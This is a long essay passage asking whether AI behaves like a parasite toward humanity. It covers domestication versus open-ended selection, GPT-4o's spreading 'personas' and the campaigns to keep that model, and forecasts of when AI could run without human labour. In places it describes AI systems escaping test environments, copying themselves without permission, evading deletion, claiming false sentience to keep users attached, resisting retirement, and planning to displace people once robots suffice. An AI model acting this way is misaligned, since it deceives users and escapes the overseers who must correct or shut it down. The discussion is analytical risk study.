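The first two slopes are clearly above zero, so parasites that multiply faster tend to be more harmful and more infectious. The third relationship is the b(a) in the formula, and its average slope is about zero. With a standard error of 0.29, the true slope could plausibly be anywhere between about −0.6 and 0.55, which is too wide a range to confirm or refute the model. Acevedo and colleagues also could not confirm that any of the relationships level off, and this leveling off is what makes an intermediate virulence best. They found only one suitable study of the link between virulence and recovery.

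Later experiments have had mixed results. *Experimental evidence for stabilizing selection on virulence in a bacterial pathogen* tested many samples of a bacterium that causes swollen eyes in finches. The more harmful ones spread faster to uninfected birds, and overall spread was greatest at intermediate levels of swelling, as the model predicts. But the number of bacteria in a bird had little effect on how fast they spread, so the usual explanation for the link between harm and spread doesn't seem to apply. Wargo, Kurath and colleagues (2021), in *Virus shedding kinetics and unconventional virulence tradeoffs*, measured virus shedding in infected trout and found that it did not fit the classical theory.

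The formula helps identify which factors matter, but it is poor at predicting how harmful a particular parasite will be. I trust the direction of its results more than their size, and I trust my figure of nine times for overworked humans least of all.

### A fungus that can finish off its host

The formula also shows why parasites rarely wipe out their hosts. A disease spreads only while each infected host infects more than one other, which requires N to be greater than (m + g + a)/b. If m + g + a is 0.4 a month and b is 0.001, the disease spreads when there are more than 400 hosts and fades once it has reduced them below that number. Even if the disease kills every host it infects, some hosts survive because too few are left to keep it going.

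This protection disappears if the parasite can live somewhere else. The chytrid fungus *Batrachochytrium dendrobatidis* infects the skin of frogs and other amphibians, upsets the balance of salts in their blood, and can stop their hearts. A 2019 survey in *Science*, led by Ben Scheele, linked it to declines in at least 501 amphibian species, including 90 presumed extinct. Other biologists have questioned the evidence for some of these cases, but few doubt that the fungus has helped drive some species extinct.

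It can do so because it infects hundreds of species and kills some much more readily than others. In south-eastern Australia, the common eastern froglet often carries the fungus without apparent harm, and can keep passing it to the endangered northern corroboree frog however rare that frog becomes. Suppose a hardy species keeps a pond infected, and the fungus kills 30% of a rarer species each year, while breeding increases the survivors by 10%. The rarer population shrinks by 23% a year, and 1,000 frogs become fewer than one in about 27 years. Losing the rarer species has almost no effect on the fungus, because it still has its other hosts.

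Myxoma virus had no such refuge. Kerr and colleagues note in the 2022 study that its original host lived in neither Australia nor Europe, so the deadliest strain had nowhere to persist unchanged while it killed off the rabbits. The large mammals that early humans hunted to extinction were in a position more like that of the frogs, because people could eat other animals and plants and so did not starve when the mammoths were gone.

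If an AI needed only some of humanity, most people would be in the corroboree frog's position. The AI could let one country's population collapse while workers elsewhere kept it running. Robots that could do human work could also keep it running, and then everyone would be in the frog's position.

### Why dependence does not settle the matter

Each of the following organisms depends on others to survive or reproduce, but they treat them very differently.

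| Organism | What it depends on | What usually happens to the other party |
|---|---|---|
| *Ophiocordyceps* | Ants | Every ant it uses dies, but colonies survive |
| Myxoma virus in South America | Forest rabbits | A harmless tumour |
| Myxoma virus in Australia in 1950 | European rabbits | Nearly every infected rabbit died |
| Chytrid fungus | Amphibians, but no single species | Some species carry it safely and others disappear |
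| Leafcutter ants | The fungus they farm | The ants feed it and spread it |

A parasite would lose everything if all its hosts vanished, but how it treats any one host depends on what it gains or loses by harming that host a little more. It tends to be mild if it is likely to need the same host for a long time, can't easily reach another, and suffers quickly when the host does. Harsh exploitation benefits the parasite when hosts are easy to replace or will soon be gone anyway, and killing the host benefits it when it spreads through the host's death.

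Even the mildest parasite in the model only refrains from harming its host and cannot spend resources on making it healthier. For care to evolve, the organism has to gain when its partner thrives. Shapiro and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which phages carried genes that protected bacteria from antibiotics, and evolved to benefit their hosts more. Leafcutter ants similarly gain from tending their fungus gardens.

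## Whether AI resembles a parasite closely enough for the comparison to hold

Natural selection produced both the fungus that kills ants and the ants that farm a fungus. Each way of treating the other species spread because it left more descendants, and no organism had to understand why. Companies, by contrast, design AI systems, train them and decide which to release. An AI may also be able to plan, change within months and move between the people it uses, and those people can retrain or delete it. Each difference affects how far parasite biology can predict what an AI would do.

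### Domesticated machines

Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, argued in 2023 that natural selection already acts on AI and will make it selfish. He relied on the biologist Richard Lewontin's three conditions for selection: individuals vary, some variants survive and reproduce better than others, and offspring inherit the difference. AI arguably meets all three, because models differ, unsuccessful ones disappear, and new ones build on old ones.

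In *The Selfish Machine?* (2025), Boudry and the philosopher Simon Friederich accept that AI meets these conditions but deny that selfishness follows. Dogs meet them too, but breeders favoured dogs that were gentle with people and killed or stopped breeding from those that attacked, so dogs are now usually meek and friendly. Boudry and Friederich argue that the result depends on who controls reproduction. People control it in a domesticated species, and animals that escape this control have gone feral. By this definition, house cats are only partly domesticated, since most choose their own mates. AI is still domesticated, because people decide which systems to develop, approve and release.

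A domesticated AI isn't necessarily safe. Boudry and Friederich point out that an army could select AI for killing, just as some breeders select dogs for aggression. Domestication can also leave the instinct for self-preservation intact. Boudry notes in his plain-language summary, also called *The Selfish Machine* (2025), that cattle and pigs still fight for their lives after thousands of years of breeding.

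Domestication could also speed up displacement. Companies buy AI partly to do work they would otherwise pay people to do. If they keep choosing the systems that do this best, AI will get better at replacing people even if it remains perfectly obedient and wants nothing for itself. But if an AI looked after people because its makers had successfully selected it for that, its care would not depend on needing human labour. It would have no reason to stop when robots arrived, so its care would be more reliable than the cultivation described by Butler or Thompson.

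Hendrycks expects competition between companies and countries to reward AI that deceives people and seeks power. Boudry and Friederich reply that flying became much safer in a fiercely competitive industry because passengers and regulators demanded safety. They admit that AI is harder to regulate. Engineers can list the main ways a nuclear reactor might fail, but AI has far more uses, and its developers don't fully understand how it works. But they point out that breeders knew nothing about DNA for most of history and still shaped their animals. Breeders have also had accidents, such as potatoes that turned out to be poisonous.

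An AI that understood how people were selecting it might hide its selfishness. Boudry and Friederich reply that this objection presupposes the selfishness it is supposed to explain. That is a fair answer to Hendrycks, but they deliberately leave aside another possible cause of selfish behaviour. Almost any long-term goal gives an AI a reason to preserve itself and gather resources, and a misaligned AI might acquire such a goal through a mistake in training. The argument about domestication therefore makes one cause of selfish AI less likely, but does not show that a dependent AI would be harmless.

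### Breeders and ecosystems

Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, in *Evolvable AI* (2026), draw a similar distinction but are much more worried. In what they call breeder scenarios, people set the standards and control reproduction. In ecosystem scenarios, selection arises by itself in an open environment and human control erodes. This second kind of selection has already produced parasites in Tierra, a simulation Boudry describes, where small programs copy themselves and compete for memory and processing time. Parasites of those parasites also evolved.

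Müller and colleagues think AI development is moving towards an ecosystem, and they doubt that the history of farming is a good guide. Selecting cows for milk and maize for bigger plants didn't make either harder to control, but selecting AI for intelligence might make it harder to control. They also point out that control over AI is already spread among many people. Anyone can copy and modify a model whose weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) are public, and a platform might then favour versions that hold users' attention or evade its filters.

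Attempts to control AI can make matters worse. The HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research's *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge* explains that imperfect control selects most strongly for traits that help AI escape it, as antibiotics select for resistant bacteria. Suppose that 1,000 copies of a self-replicating AI are loose, and that 10 of them are good at hiding. A search deletes 99% of the ordinary copies but only half of the hidden ones, leaving about 10 ordinary copies and 5 hidden ones. If the survivors multiply at the same rate and people repeat the search, the hidden copies' share of the total will have risen from 1% to about 96%.

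The research centre adds that AI and humanity use some of the same resources, so an efficient self-replicating system would eventually take some that people need to survive. AI would then be a competitor as well as a parasite. A parasite loses something when its host dies, but a competitor may gain. An AI that needed electricians and also wanted their electricity would be both, and once it no longer needed their work it would be only a competitor.

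Boudry replied in a blog post and in Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026). Boudry argues that users with different tastes act as breeders, which is nothing like blind selection. Medieval farmers produced crop varieties without any central plan, and dog breeders selected for many different traits. If someone selects a chatbot for addictiveness, the harm comes from human greed, as it does with cigarettes. Müller and colleagues consider the Darwin Gödel Machine, a system that rewrites its own code, a step towards open-ended evolution. Boudry counts it as breeding because people chose the coding tests that largely determine which versions produce successors.

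The comparison with cigarettes identifies who is responsible, but it doesn't make the product less harmful. A company could select for an AI that kept its users dependent and unwell, even if no AI went feral. Boudry's other main example is chess computers, which became far stronger than people without becoming harder to control. This is weak evidence about future AI because a chess program has no model of itself or of how it was trained, as Boudry and Friederich say, so it couldn't try to escape.

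Boudry's critics Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) argue in their July *Reply to Boudry* that breeding can go wrong because people can only test how a complex AI behaves, and tests are likely to miss rare but catastrophic failures. They cite experiments in which AI systems copied themselves without explicit instructions, or made unauthorised copies by exploiting weaknesses in other computers. They accept that this ability did not evolve, but think it could allow uncontrolled evolution to begin. They want regulation before anyone can be sure how close the danger is, because the worst outcome is the collapse of human society.

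Boudry, in *What Does AI Want?*, responds that precaution can also do harm. Several countries, for example, suspended a Covid vaccine over fears of blood clots, although it prevented more clots than it caused. Boudry also argues that today's models don't deceive people for their own benefit, because whether they are copied in the future doesn't depend on whether the deception succeeds. A reader of the essay objected that an agent system running on OpenAI's models had recently broken out of an isolated test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a site where people share AI models. An AI that can break out has one of the abilities it would need to live without its breeders, even if it breaks out only to finish a task and doesn't reproduce.

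The two sides disagree less than the exchange suggests. Boudry supports the other side's proposal to ban the release of self-replicating AI agents, though he expects some to get loose eventually anyway. The two sides still disagree about how soon that could happen, how much damage the agents would do, and how much the world should give up to prevent it. In *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, Rana and Singh (2026) argue that regulators can't use the distinction between breeders and ecosystems until someone turns it into measurable thresholds. They propose testing what a model can do and also assessing the ability of the whole system around it to evolve.

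### An AI can plan to leave

If an AI escaped its breeders, it might still not evolve as a parasite does. Boudry and Friederich think a superintelligent AI would probably design its own successors, because it would have no reason to leave its future to blind trial and error. Findings about virulence would then be a poor guide to its behaviour. A commenter on *Persona Parasitology* similarly distinguished evolutionary from economic parasites. An organism that evolved as a parasite has to live as one, but a capable reasoner could choose parasitism, predation or cooperation, whichever served its goals.

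In the short term, an AI's ability to plan makes it more likely to cultivate humans. Unlike a parasite, an AI might work out that a clinic would pay for itself in eight years, and notice when it is about to run out of hosts.

But an AI that can plan can also prepare to live without people. *Ophiocordyceps* can't prepare to live without ants, because natural selection doesn't favour a useless trait for benefits it might bring later. An AI could run expensive, unreliable robots at a loss for years because it expected to need them. Planning therefore favours caring for people at first and displacing them later, at a time that depends partly on progress in robotics.

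### Fast change and borrowed abilities

AI is also unlikely to become trapped in a partnership the way leafcutter ants did when they lost the ability to make arginine. An AI needn't lose abilities it doesn't use. It could store the software for running a power station indefinitely, using almost no resources, even while people did the work. If those people later lost their skills, humanity could come to depend on AI permanently while AI kept the option of leaving.

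AI can also acquire abilities from unrelated systems. Open Forum's *The evolution of AI* (2026) compares this with bacteria, which can copy genes for antibiotic resistance from very different bacteria instead of relying on a useful mutation. According to Müller and colleagues, a language model might identify which functions it needed to survive and replicate, then find and incorporate code that provides them.

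Workers' protection could therefore disappear suddenly. If one AI learned to control a robot that can repair chip-making machines, every other AI that can use a compatible robot could have the same skill within hours. The robots would still take time to build, but nobody would have to train them one at a time, as companies train human technicians.

The best biological reason to expect mildness is that a parasite inherited within one family of hosts needs that family to thrive. This reason is weaker if AIs can borrow useful traits from one another, because a trait's survival then doesn't depend on any particular group of people. Boudry and Friederich point out that such sharing also makes natural selection less effective, since it blurs the lines of descent on which selection acts. This makes predictions of greater harm based on natural selection less reliable too.

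### Replaceable users and scarce engineers

Most parasites can live on only certain species, and many on only one. An AI can serve millions of people at once, move to another company, or run in another country, and a chatbot service that loses one user to despair loses only one subscription. Parasites tend to exploit hosts harder when they can easily find new ones, so this difference makes an AI less likely to take care of the people it depends on.

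An AI can replace its users more easily than the people who keep it running, such as chip engineers. If the biology of parasites is any guide, an AI that acted in its own interest would protect the engineers but take little care with its users. The number of people who use a system is therefore weak evidence of how many of them it has a reason to protect.

Robots would be a new kind of host, and they would suit AI much better than any animal suits a parasite. The chytrid fungus can survive the loss of a rare frog because hardier species carry it, but it can't create more of those species. An AI could design the robots that replaced its human workers, order more of them and change them if they worked poorly. Of the differences between AI and parasites, this one most clearly favours displacement.

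### Hosts that can change the parasite

People can change how an AI behaves, which ants can't do with a fungus. Goldman (2025), in *OpenAI reversed an update that made ChatGPT a suck-up*, reports that OpenAI withdrew a change to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, after the model became too flattering. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) describes SpiralBench, a test in which one language model plays a user and talks to a chatbot for 20 turns, starting from one of 30 prompts on themes such as mania, conspiracy theories and AI consciousness. In the summer of 2025, GPT-5, a later model, flattered the simulated users and escalated their ideas much less than GPT-4o did, and pushed back more.

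Corrections like these should make AI treat people better, but people can only correct what they notice, and flattery is hard to notice because people enjoy it. The threat of deletion gives an AI with plans of its own a reason to behave well for now, but it may also speed up the displacement of people, as the risk of strikes did in the model of robot costs.

### Chatbots that got users to spread them

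The parasite comparison has had one practical test, which involved AI much weaker than the systems in these arguments. *The Rise of Parasitic AI* (Adele Lopez, September 2025) described chatbot personas that seemed to get their users to spread them. Lopez looked through hundreds and possibly thousands of accounts, mostly on Reddit, and found almost no cases before January 2025. They suddenly became common at the start of April, and nearly all seemed to begin with GPT-4o.

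A typical user announced in April that their chatbot had "awakened", and soon posted long mystical texts it had written about spirals and consciousness. By June many of these users were working on a project with their chatbot. Some published "seeds", prompts designed to bring out similar personas in other people's chatbots. Others made "spores", files that would let a particular persona reappear in a later conversation or a different model. Some texts were meant to end up in the training data of future models. When Lopez tried a few seeds on GPT-5, about half worked.

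Lopez called a persona parasitic only if it harmed its user, usually by reinforcing false beliefs, and thought most did. But some cases seemed harmless, and the effects ranged from preventing suicide to causing it. Lopez thought the pattern had most likely arisen without any planning by the AI.

One reader objected to the word "parasite", arguing that if users believed a conscious being was in distress, they were making a mistake out of kindness, and that any explanation of why the texts spread had to include what people believed about them. Lopez replied that an infected ant might also feel happy and want to share the feeling, but it would still have a parasite. Both could be right, since the reader is explaining why users post the texts and Lopez is describing what the posting does.

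### The predictions for late 2026

In *Persona Parasitology* (February 2026), Douglas made four predictions that should hold if the comparison is useful. Douglas argued that the pattern of text is what reproduces, and that the persona is more like a symptom. A persona could therefore be sincerely kind while the text that produced it spread in ways that harmed its users. Nobody seems to have tested the predictions systematically, but there is some evidence on each.

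| Prediction | Evidence by late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Distinct strains appear, each suited to one way of spreading | No clear sign of them |
| Useful behaviour, such as asking to be kept alive, lasts longer than spirals and other decoration | Too few later cases to tell |
| If companies suppress the personas, subtler ones replace them within months | New cases seem to have become rare instead |
| Harm splits into very mild and very severe cases | Unknown, because people seldom report mild cases |

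Douglas set a deadline for the first prediction, writing that if the personas still looked much the same in late 2026, with the same style and the same kind of user, this would be evidence against strong selection. The phenomenon seems to have shrunk. Lopez saw a noticeable decline in August 2025, when OpenAI first withdrew GPT-4o, and a commenter on Douglas's post judged that the model's retirement had ended new cases on a large scale. This is an informal impression, and small groups on private forums would be easy to miss.

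The result is weak evidence against the comparison, because strains may have had too little time to appear. Douglas had warned that they might take longer if the personas stayed rare. GPT-4o was withdrawn 128 days after the start of April 2025, which allowed about nine generations if a persona took two weeks to produce another, or about 64 if it took two days. Even in a laboratory where researchers had arranged strong selection, Bull's phages needed a few dozen generations to become milder.

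The third prediction fared worse, for a reason that also applies to more capable AI. An antibiotic leaves some bacteria alive, and the survivors evolve. But when a company withdraws a model that only it can run, no copy stays in use to become better at hiding. Companies can't withdraw models whose weights are public. Lopez expected personas to persist in those models, but so far they don't seem to have flourished there.

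A simpler explanation is that GPT-4o agreed with people too readily. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (2026) models a user who weighs evidence perfectly but talks to a chatbot that is biased towards agreeing. Even this user can become confident of something false. The paper cites a support project that had documented almost 300 cases of delusional spiraling, and reports that people had linked serious cases to at least 14 deaths. In this account, the same model produces the same kind of conversation with many users, without anything passing from one user to the next.

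The two explanations predict different outcomes once the model is no longer available. If personas were spreading like parasites, the successful ones should have established themselves in other models, whereas if the cause was a flaw in one model, most new cases should stop. What people have observed is closer to the second prediction. Lopez did find users carrying personas to other chatbots, often at the persona's suggestion, but this doesn't seem to have been enough to keep the phenomenon going.

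### The campaigns to keep GPT-4o

OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 7 August 2025, the day it released GPT-5. Many users grieved as if a friend or lover had died, according to Lopez, and their protests brought the model back within days. Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* describes the company's series of apologies and "strategic retreat". OpenAI retired the model from ChatGPT again in February 2026, so the first campaign kept it available for about six more months.

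Host manipulation means that a parasite causes a change in its host's behaviour and that the change helps the parasite survive. The protests did help GPT-4o survive, but ordinary attachment explains much of why people protested. They had talked to the model every day, and it disappeared with little warning. In 1985, angry customers made Coca-Cola bring back its original recipe in under three months, and nobody thinks the drink had manipulated them. Many of GPT-4o's defenders may simply have preferred how it wrote.

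Unlike a soft drink, GPT-4o could generate arguments in its own favor. Some of the users Lopez followed posted manifestos and demands for AI rights that their chatbots had largely written. Lopez first thought the model had found this effective tactic by luck, but later became less sure. Nothing shows that the model planned the campaign, and the users Lopez followed may have been a small share of the people who protested.

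*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) suggests how attachment and manipulation could mix. It examined the conversations of 19 people who said that chatbots had harmed them psychologically. The chatbots misrepresented themselves as sentient in 21.2% of their messages. Such claims, and declarations of romantic interest, were much more common in longer conversations. The claims may have kept people talking, or people who talked for longer may have drawn them out, but the logs don't show which. The 19 people also don't represent ordinary users, because all of them reported harm.

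Someone who wrongly believes that a chatbot is conscious has a strong reason to try to save it. If the chatbot's own false claims created that belief, they changed the user's behaviour in a way that helped it survive, even if it intended nothing. "Manipulation" is a reasonable description of those cases, but not of cases where people just missed a pleasant writing style. Researchers could separate the two by testing whether users whose chatbots claimed to be sentient campaigned more to save them than equally heavy users whose chatbots did not.

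The episode is also a small counterexample to Boudry's claim that a model's future doesn't depend on how well it deceives people. GPT-4o stayed available because people were fond of it, and some were fond of it because of untrue things it had said. People still did the selecting, as Boudry would point out, but they selected a model they would miss, which isn't necessarily one that is good for them. An AI that wanted to survive could learn from this that it is easier to make people fond of it than to make them healthy or prosperous. GPT-4o's admirers could only delay its retirement, because OpenAI could run its business without them, but grid operators who felt the same way about an AI could help keep it running.

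## How long AI will go on needing human labour

Chip engineers and grid operators have leverage over an AI only while it can't make chips or run power stations without them. Forecasts of how long it will need them range from a few years to forever.

### Self-sufficient AI

In January 2026 Cotra wrote in Planned Obsolescence that a self-sufficient AI population, one that could keep copying itself if every human died, might exist within five years and more likely than not would exist within ten. She proposed this milestone because people disagreed about whether "artificial general intelligence" had already arrived, whereas self-sufficient AI clearly had not.

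An AI's self-sufficiency depends on what people have deployed as well as on what the AI can do. An AI might know how to maintain a power grid with robots while people still did the job and few robots existed. If everyone then died, the grid might fail before the AI could build enough robots to maintain it. Cotra expects this gap between ability and deployment to last no more than a couple of years. AI companies already automate as much of their own research as they can, and she thinks they could take over parts of the supply chain that were slow to automate. Her argument is more convincing for AI companies than for mines and electricity grids, where equipment lasts for decades and regulators are cautious.

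She also expects a period in which robots do most of the work but people still do odd jobs throughout the supply chain, and it is unclear, perhaps even to an AI, how hard those people would be to replace.

### Leading research while depending on people

In a later post in Planned Obsolescence, Cotra described three stages of automation. She defined them by what would happen to an industry if all its people, or all its machines, suddenly disappeared:

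- **Adequacy.** Machines can produce something without people, even if very little. No major industry has ever reached this point. Combine harvesters make farmers far more productive, but without farmers they would stand still.
- **Parity.** Losing the machines would reduce output more than losing the people would.
- **Supremacy.** Output would rise if the people left. Chess has reached this stage, since a human partner can at best agree with the computer's moves.

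The table gives invented figures for an industry that produces 100 when people and machines work together.

| Stage | Output without people | Output without machines |
|---|---|---|
| Before adequacy | 0 | 10 |
| Adequacy | 5 | 10 |
| Parity | 40 | 35 |
| Supremacy | 105 | 20 |

An AI at the adequacy stage could survive the loss of humanity but would lose 95% of its output. At parity it would still lose 60%. Its interest in keeping people would therefore fade gradually after it became able to survive without them, and would disappear only at supremacy. A patient AI might accept even a 95% loss if it could rebuild quickly and thought people were dangerous.

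Cotra applies the scale separately to AI research and to AI production, which covers chips, chip plants, the factories that equip those plants, power stations and everything else needed to make and run AI. She thought AI would probably become adequate at research within a couple of years, and would not have been very surprised if it already was. She expected parity a couple of years after that and supremacy within another year. AI would reach these levels later in production, because production also requires AI to be in enough places and to have enough robots.

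There may be several years in which AI does most of the research on AI while people still make every chip it runs on. Both the argument that a dependent AI would look after people and the argument that it would be working to replace them apply best to this period.

How long AI will need human labour depends partly on how well it learns. Cotra expects systems that have reached supremacy in research to learn new skills, including mining and chip making, from far less data than today's systems. This would save time, but a new mine would still take time to dig, and a batch of chips would still have to go through the plant before anyone knew whether they worked.

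The moment of adequacy, when AI could first manage without human labour, would also be easy to miss. As Cotra points out, nobody would hand research over to AI systems that could barely do it. No company is likely to send all the workers home from a chip plant to test whether AI could run it.

### Ten years or fifty

Cotra, who works at the AI evaluation group METR, defended her forecast in a 2026 debate with Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who writes the newsletter Understanding AI. In the debate, published as *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, Lee gave self-sufficient AI a less than 10% chance of arriving within 20 years. His median estimate was 50 years, and he thought there was a 10% or 20% chance that it would never arrive.

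Lee's main reason is that machines in the physical world have usually taken longer than people expected. Six years earlier he had seen small wheeled robots from a company called Starship deliver lunches at a university. They worked well, and he wrote that they seemed about to be everywhere. The company has since grown a great deal, but its robots still aren't everywhere. Lee doubts that they needed any major technical breakthrough, and suspects that repairs, supervision and thin profits slowed their spread.

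Robotics has also moved faster than an expert expected. In September 2025 the roboticist Benjie Holson published 15 household challenges for robots, such as opening a door with a key and hanging up a buttoned shirt. He thought they would take years, but the company Physical Intelligence completed 11 of them within months, according to Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots*. Holson's challenges tested only whether a robot could do a task at all, whereas Starship's robots could already do their job but were slow to spread. Both cases fit a future in which robots learn to do most manual work fairly soon but take much longer to replace the people who do it now.

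### Hands and brains

Cotra and Lee agreed that today's humanoid robots aren't very useful, but disagreed about why. Lee blames their bodies, especially their hands. A human hand has many touch sensors and can move very precisely. He said robots can dance fairly easily but find it hard to pick something up without crushing it. Cotra suspects that their brains are the bigger problem, as she thinks they were for self-driving cars. If she is right, better AI could make existing robots much more useful almost at once.

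Hands are still a weakness for robots. Humanoid.guide's *Google DeepMind demonstrates Gemini Robotics 2 humanoid control* gives results for a humanoid with five-fingered hands running one of Google DeepMind's models. The robot succeeded in 92% of attempts to unscrew a light bulb but only 36% of attempts to screw one in. It tied a rubbish bag in 44% of attempts and completed a dustpan task in 32%. Robot arms with simple grippers succeeded 74% to 90% of the time, though at different tasks. In November 2026 DeepMind announced a successor, Gemini Robotics 2.5, with success rates 30% to 100% higher in laboratory tests. An increase of that size would raise a 40% success rate to between 52% and 80%.

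Tests also show weaknesses in the language models that could control robots. For *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?*, Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that compares AI models, had nine of them control a simulated humanoid in ten household and industrial tasks. Laurente-Ticong reports in *OpenAI Leads a Humanoid Robot Benchmark* that the best model, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 61 of its 100 trials. All nine got full marks for walking through a warehouse without disturbing the packages. None got any laundry into a washing machine, and in 90 attempts at loading a dishwasher they put only five dishes in the rack. They could lift a box onto a shelf only by squeezing it between the robot's palms.

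The test shows that a general-purpose model can direct a humanoid body through some useful tasks with only a few practice runs. A separate program kept the robot balanced, so the test doesn't show that the model could control a body unaided. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, found the same limit in its own tests. Language models mostly failed at driving a robot's joints directly, but could complete real tasks when they supervised a controller trained for that robot.

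Another test helps to separate the limits of AI models from those of robot bodies. Robots' Last Exam, which Kiến Thức's *AI vẫn bất lực khi điều khiển robot* describes, tested nine models on 16 complete jobs in simulated cafés, shops, warehouses and laboratories. In one version the models controlled free-floating grippers instead of a robot body, and the best model, Claude Fable 5.2, finished five jobs. When the models had to control a realistic two-armed robot, none of them finished any. The body made the jobs harder, as Lee would expect, but the best model failed at most of them even without one.

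AI's difficulty with physical work lies partly in the software that connects the model to the robot. Laurente-Ticong describes an experiment in which GPT-6.2 Astra used robot arms to stand three bottles upright. It succeeded in five of ten attempts and typically took 16.6 minutes. With new control software but the same model and arms, it succeeded every time and typically took four minutes. Wang Xingxing, the founder of the robot maker Unitree, calls the mismatch between an AI's instructions and a robot's movements a "last millimetre" gap. Dir.bg's *Хуманоидни роботи на Unitree вече рисуват и играят шах без предварително обучение* reports that he expects the industry to close it within one or two years. Wang sells robots, so he has a reason to be optimistic. At the event where he spoke, a co-founder of the chip maker Moore Threads warned that data was still scarce and hardware still expensive.

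Better software can't give a robot a sense of touch. During the debate, the moderator, Clara Collier, raised the roboticist Rodney Brooks's argument that engineers don't yet have sensors that can record what human hands feel, so they can't train robots on that data. She also gave the usual reply, that robots might make up for poor touch with other sensors, as self-driving cars use radar and lasers to make up for cameras that are worse than eyes.

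### Reliability and repair

A robot that kept breaking down would be a poor substitute for a human worker, even if it had perfect hands. Lee contrasts the human body, which can work for decades and heals when it is cut, with a prototype robot that might cost a million dollars, run for an hour or two on a battery, and need repairs after a few days. Even a very clever robot isn't worth buying if a motor in its elbow wears out every week.

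The best recent evidence comes from two working Mercedes-Benz factories, in Hungary and Germany. Infobae's *Google prueba robot humanoide en fábricas de Mercedes-Benz* (2026) reports that a humanoid running Gemini Robotics 2.5 took metal brackets out of bins and put them in trays in the order each car needed. It succeeded 96% of the time, which shows that a humanoid can do a useful, repetitive job on a production line. The published results don't include how often the robot needed repairs or whether it cost less than a worker.

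A 96% success rate also leaves a lot for people to do. If a robot handled 1,000 brackets in an eight-hour shift, it would get 40 wrong, or one every 12 minutes. At 99%, somebody would have to step in every 48 minutes, and at 99.99%, once every ten shifts. Errors matter even more in long jobs. A robot that succeeds at each step 96% of the time will get through 20 steps in a row only 44% of the time, unless it can correct its own mistakes.

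The last few per cent may take the longest. UA.News' *Google DeepMind unveils new AI version for robots* reports that DeepMind's Kanishka Rao said closing the remaining 4% gap would be hard. In the same article, the company's head of robotics, Carolina Parada, says developers must choose between the highest accuracy at particular tasks and the ability to do many different ones. A self-sufficient AI would need both. Lee makes a similar point about the self-driving car company Waymo, whose software handled about 99% of situations correctly ten years ago, but nobody could predict how long it would take to reach 99.99%.

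Some robots already exceed 96% reliability. GEN-1, a model from the robotics company Generalist, reached 99% on tasks such as folding boxes, according to *From folding boxes to fixing vacuums, GEN-1 robotics model hits 99% reliability*. Generalist trained it on more than half a million hours of data from people who wore sensor-equipped pincers while doing manual tasks.

Lee argues that for most jobs, a simple robot bolted to the floor can do 90% of the work more cheaply than a humanoid, provided a person carries the parts to it. He expects companies to leave the rest to people, even as robots come to do 95% to 99% of many jobs.

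The International Federation of Robotics' *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally* counted five million industrial robots in 2025, 9% more than the year before and more than twice as many as seven years earlier. Factories installed over 600,000 during the year and should install about 806,000 in 2029. These figures show that factories keep automating particular tasks, but not that they need fewer people. A company that buys robots may also expand and hire, and a factory with twice as many robots may still be unable to run without workers.

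Cotra thinks general-purpose robots will eventually do the last few per cent too. She points out that programmers automated arithmetic and chess one at a time, but language models learned coding, conversation and essay writing together because they trained on a very broad range of text. She expects physical work to follow the same pattern. In a review of what robots can do, the research group Epoch AI found some early support for this. Every leading company working on the hardest household and industrial tasks now starts from a broadly trained model instead of training a new one for each task.

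Machines might also replace people without becoming like them. Lee suggests that steel and plastic may never match living tissue at some tasks, just as engineers can build airliners but not a bird that lands on a branch. Cotra replies that a superintelligent AI might skip humanoid robots and develop tiny, partly biological machines that copy themselves. Lee thinks such machines could take decades to develop. The disagreement depends on how quickly an AI much smarter than people could invent things, so data on today's robots can't settle it.

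### What chip workers know

Lee thinks that if everyone in the semiconductor industry disappeared but their machines and textbooks remained, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the plants. His reason is that thousands of people in Taiwan each know something that isn't written down, such as which settings stop a particular machine from failing.

Cotra has two answers. The first is that companies will train AI on what workers know while those workers are still there, because automating their jobs is profitable. The second is that an AI that learned quickly could read the textbooks, do the job badly at first and improve by trial and error. The first answer depends on workers sharing what they know, and people who expect a machine to replace them may not want to. The second takes time, which an AI might not have if it had lost its workers and its chips were wearing out.

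The debaters also disagree about how much companies would gain from automating chip plants. Lee doubts that a plant would run much faster without people, and assumes that machines already do most of its routine work. Cotra replies that the gain would come from building more plants. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most advanced chips, can't supply as many as AI companies want, and new plants in America struggle to find trained staff. If a shortage of experts limits new plants, then the experts' knowledge, which is the hardest to automate, is also the most profitable to automate. Companies would then have reason to invest heavily in automating it, but that wouldn't make the problem any easier.

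Neither of them had figures on how automated chip plants are now. Cotra suggested that someone go through the whole AI supply chain and record what people and machines each do at every step. No one seems to have published such a study, so forecasts about the part of the chain that is hardest to replace rest mostly on general impressions.

### How many people AI needs

Cotra guesses that it takes tens of millions of people to sustain today's AI systems, and Lee agrees. They disagree about how far that number could fall before robots can do everything.

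Cotra thinks the number of people AI needs could fall to thousands. Millions of robots would do most of the physical work, and people would do the remaining tasks, as they do in the most automated factories today. Lee thinks AI would need far more people, because somebody has to climb telephone poles, move through crawl spaces to connect cables, and be at a mine in Chile when a machine there does something unexpected. These jobs are spread around the world, so a small group living in one place couldn't do them all. Lee did not settle on a number, but mentioned figures from millions to hundreds of millions.

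Lee thinks an AI could run a society by directing human labour at least a decade before robots could replace people and make it fully self-sufficient, though he hopes people wouldn't put up with being directed this way.

The number of people AI needs depends on how many sites the work is spread across, as well as on how much work there is. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose AI needs 30 million people now. If robots took over 99% of their work, 300,000 people could do the rest, and at 99.99% only 3,000 would be needed. But suppose the supply chain includes 50,000 mines, power stations, factories and other sites that must each have one person on hand at all times. Covering all 168 hours of the week at one site takes 4.2 people working 40 hours each, so AI would need about 210,000 people even if they hardly ever had anything to do.

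An AI could reduce that number by moving its industry to fewer sites, by storing spare parts, or by flying in specialists and accepting delays. An AI that was also trying to grow would find this harder, because it would keep opening new sites.

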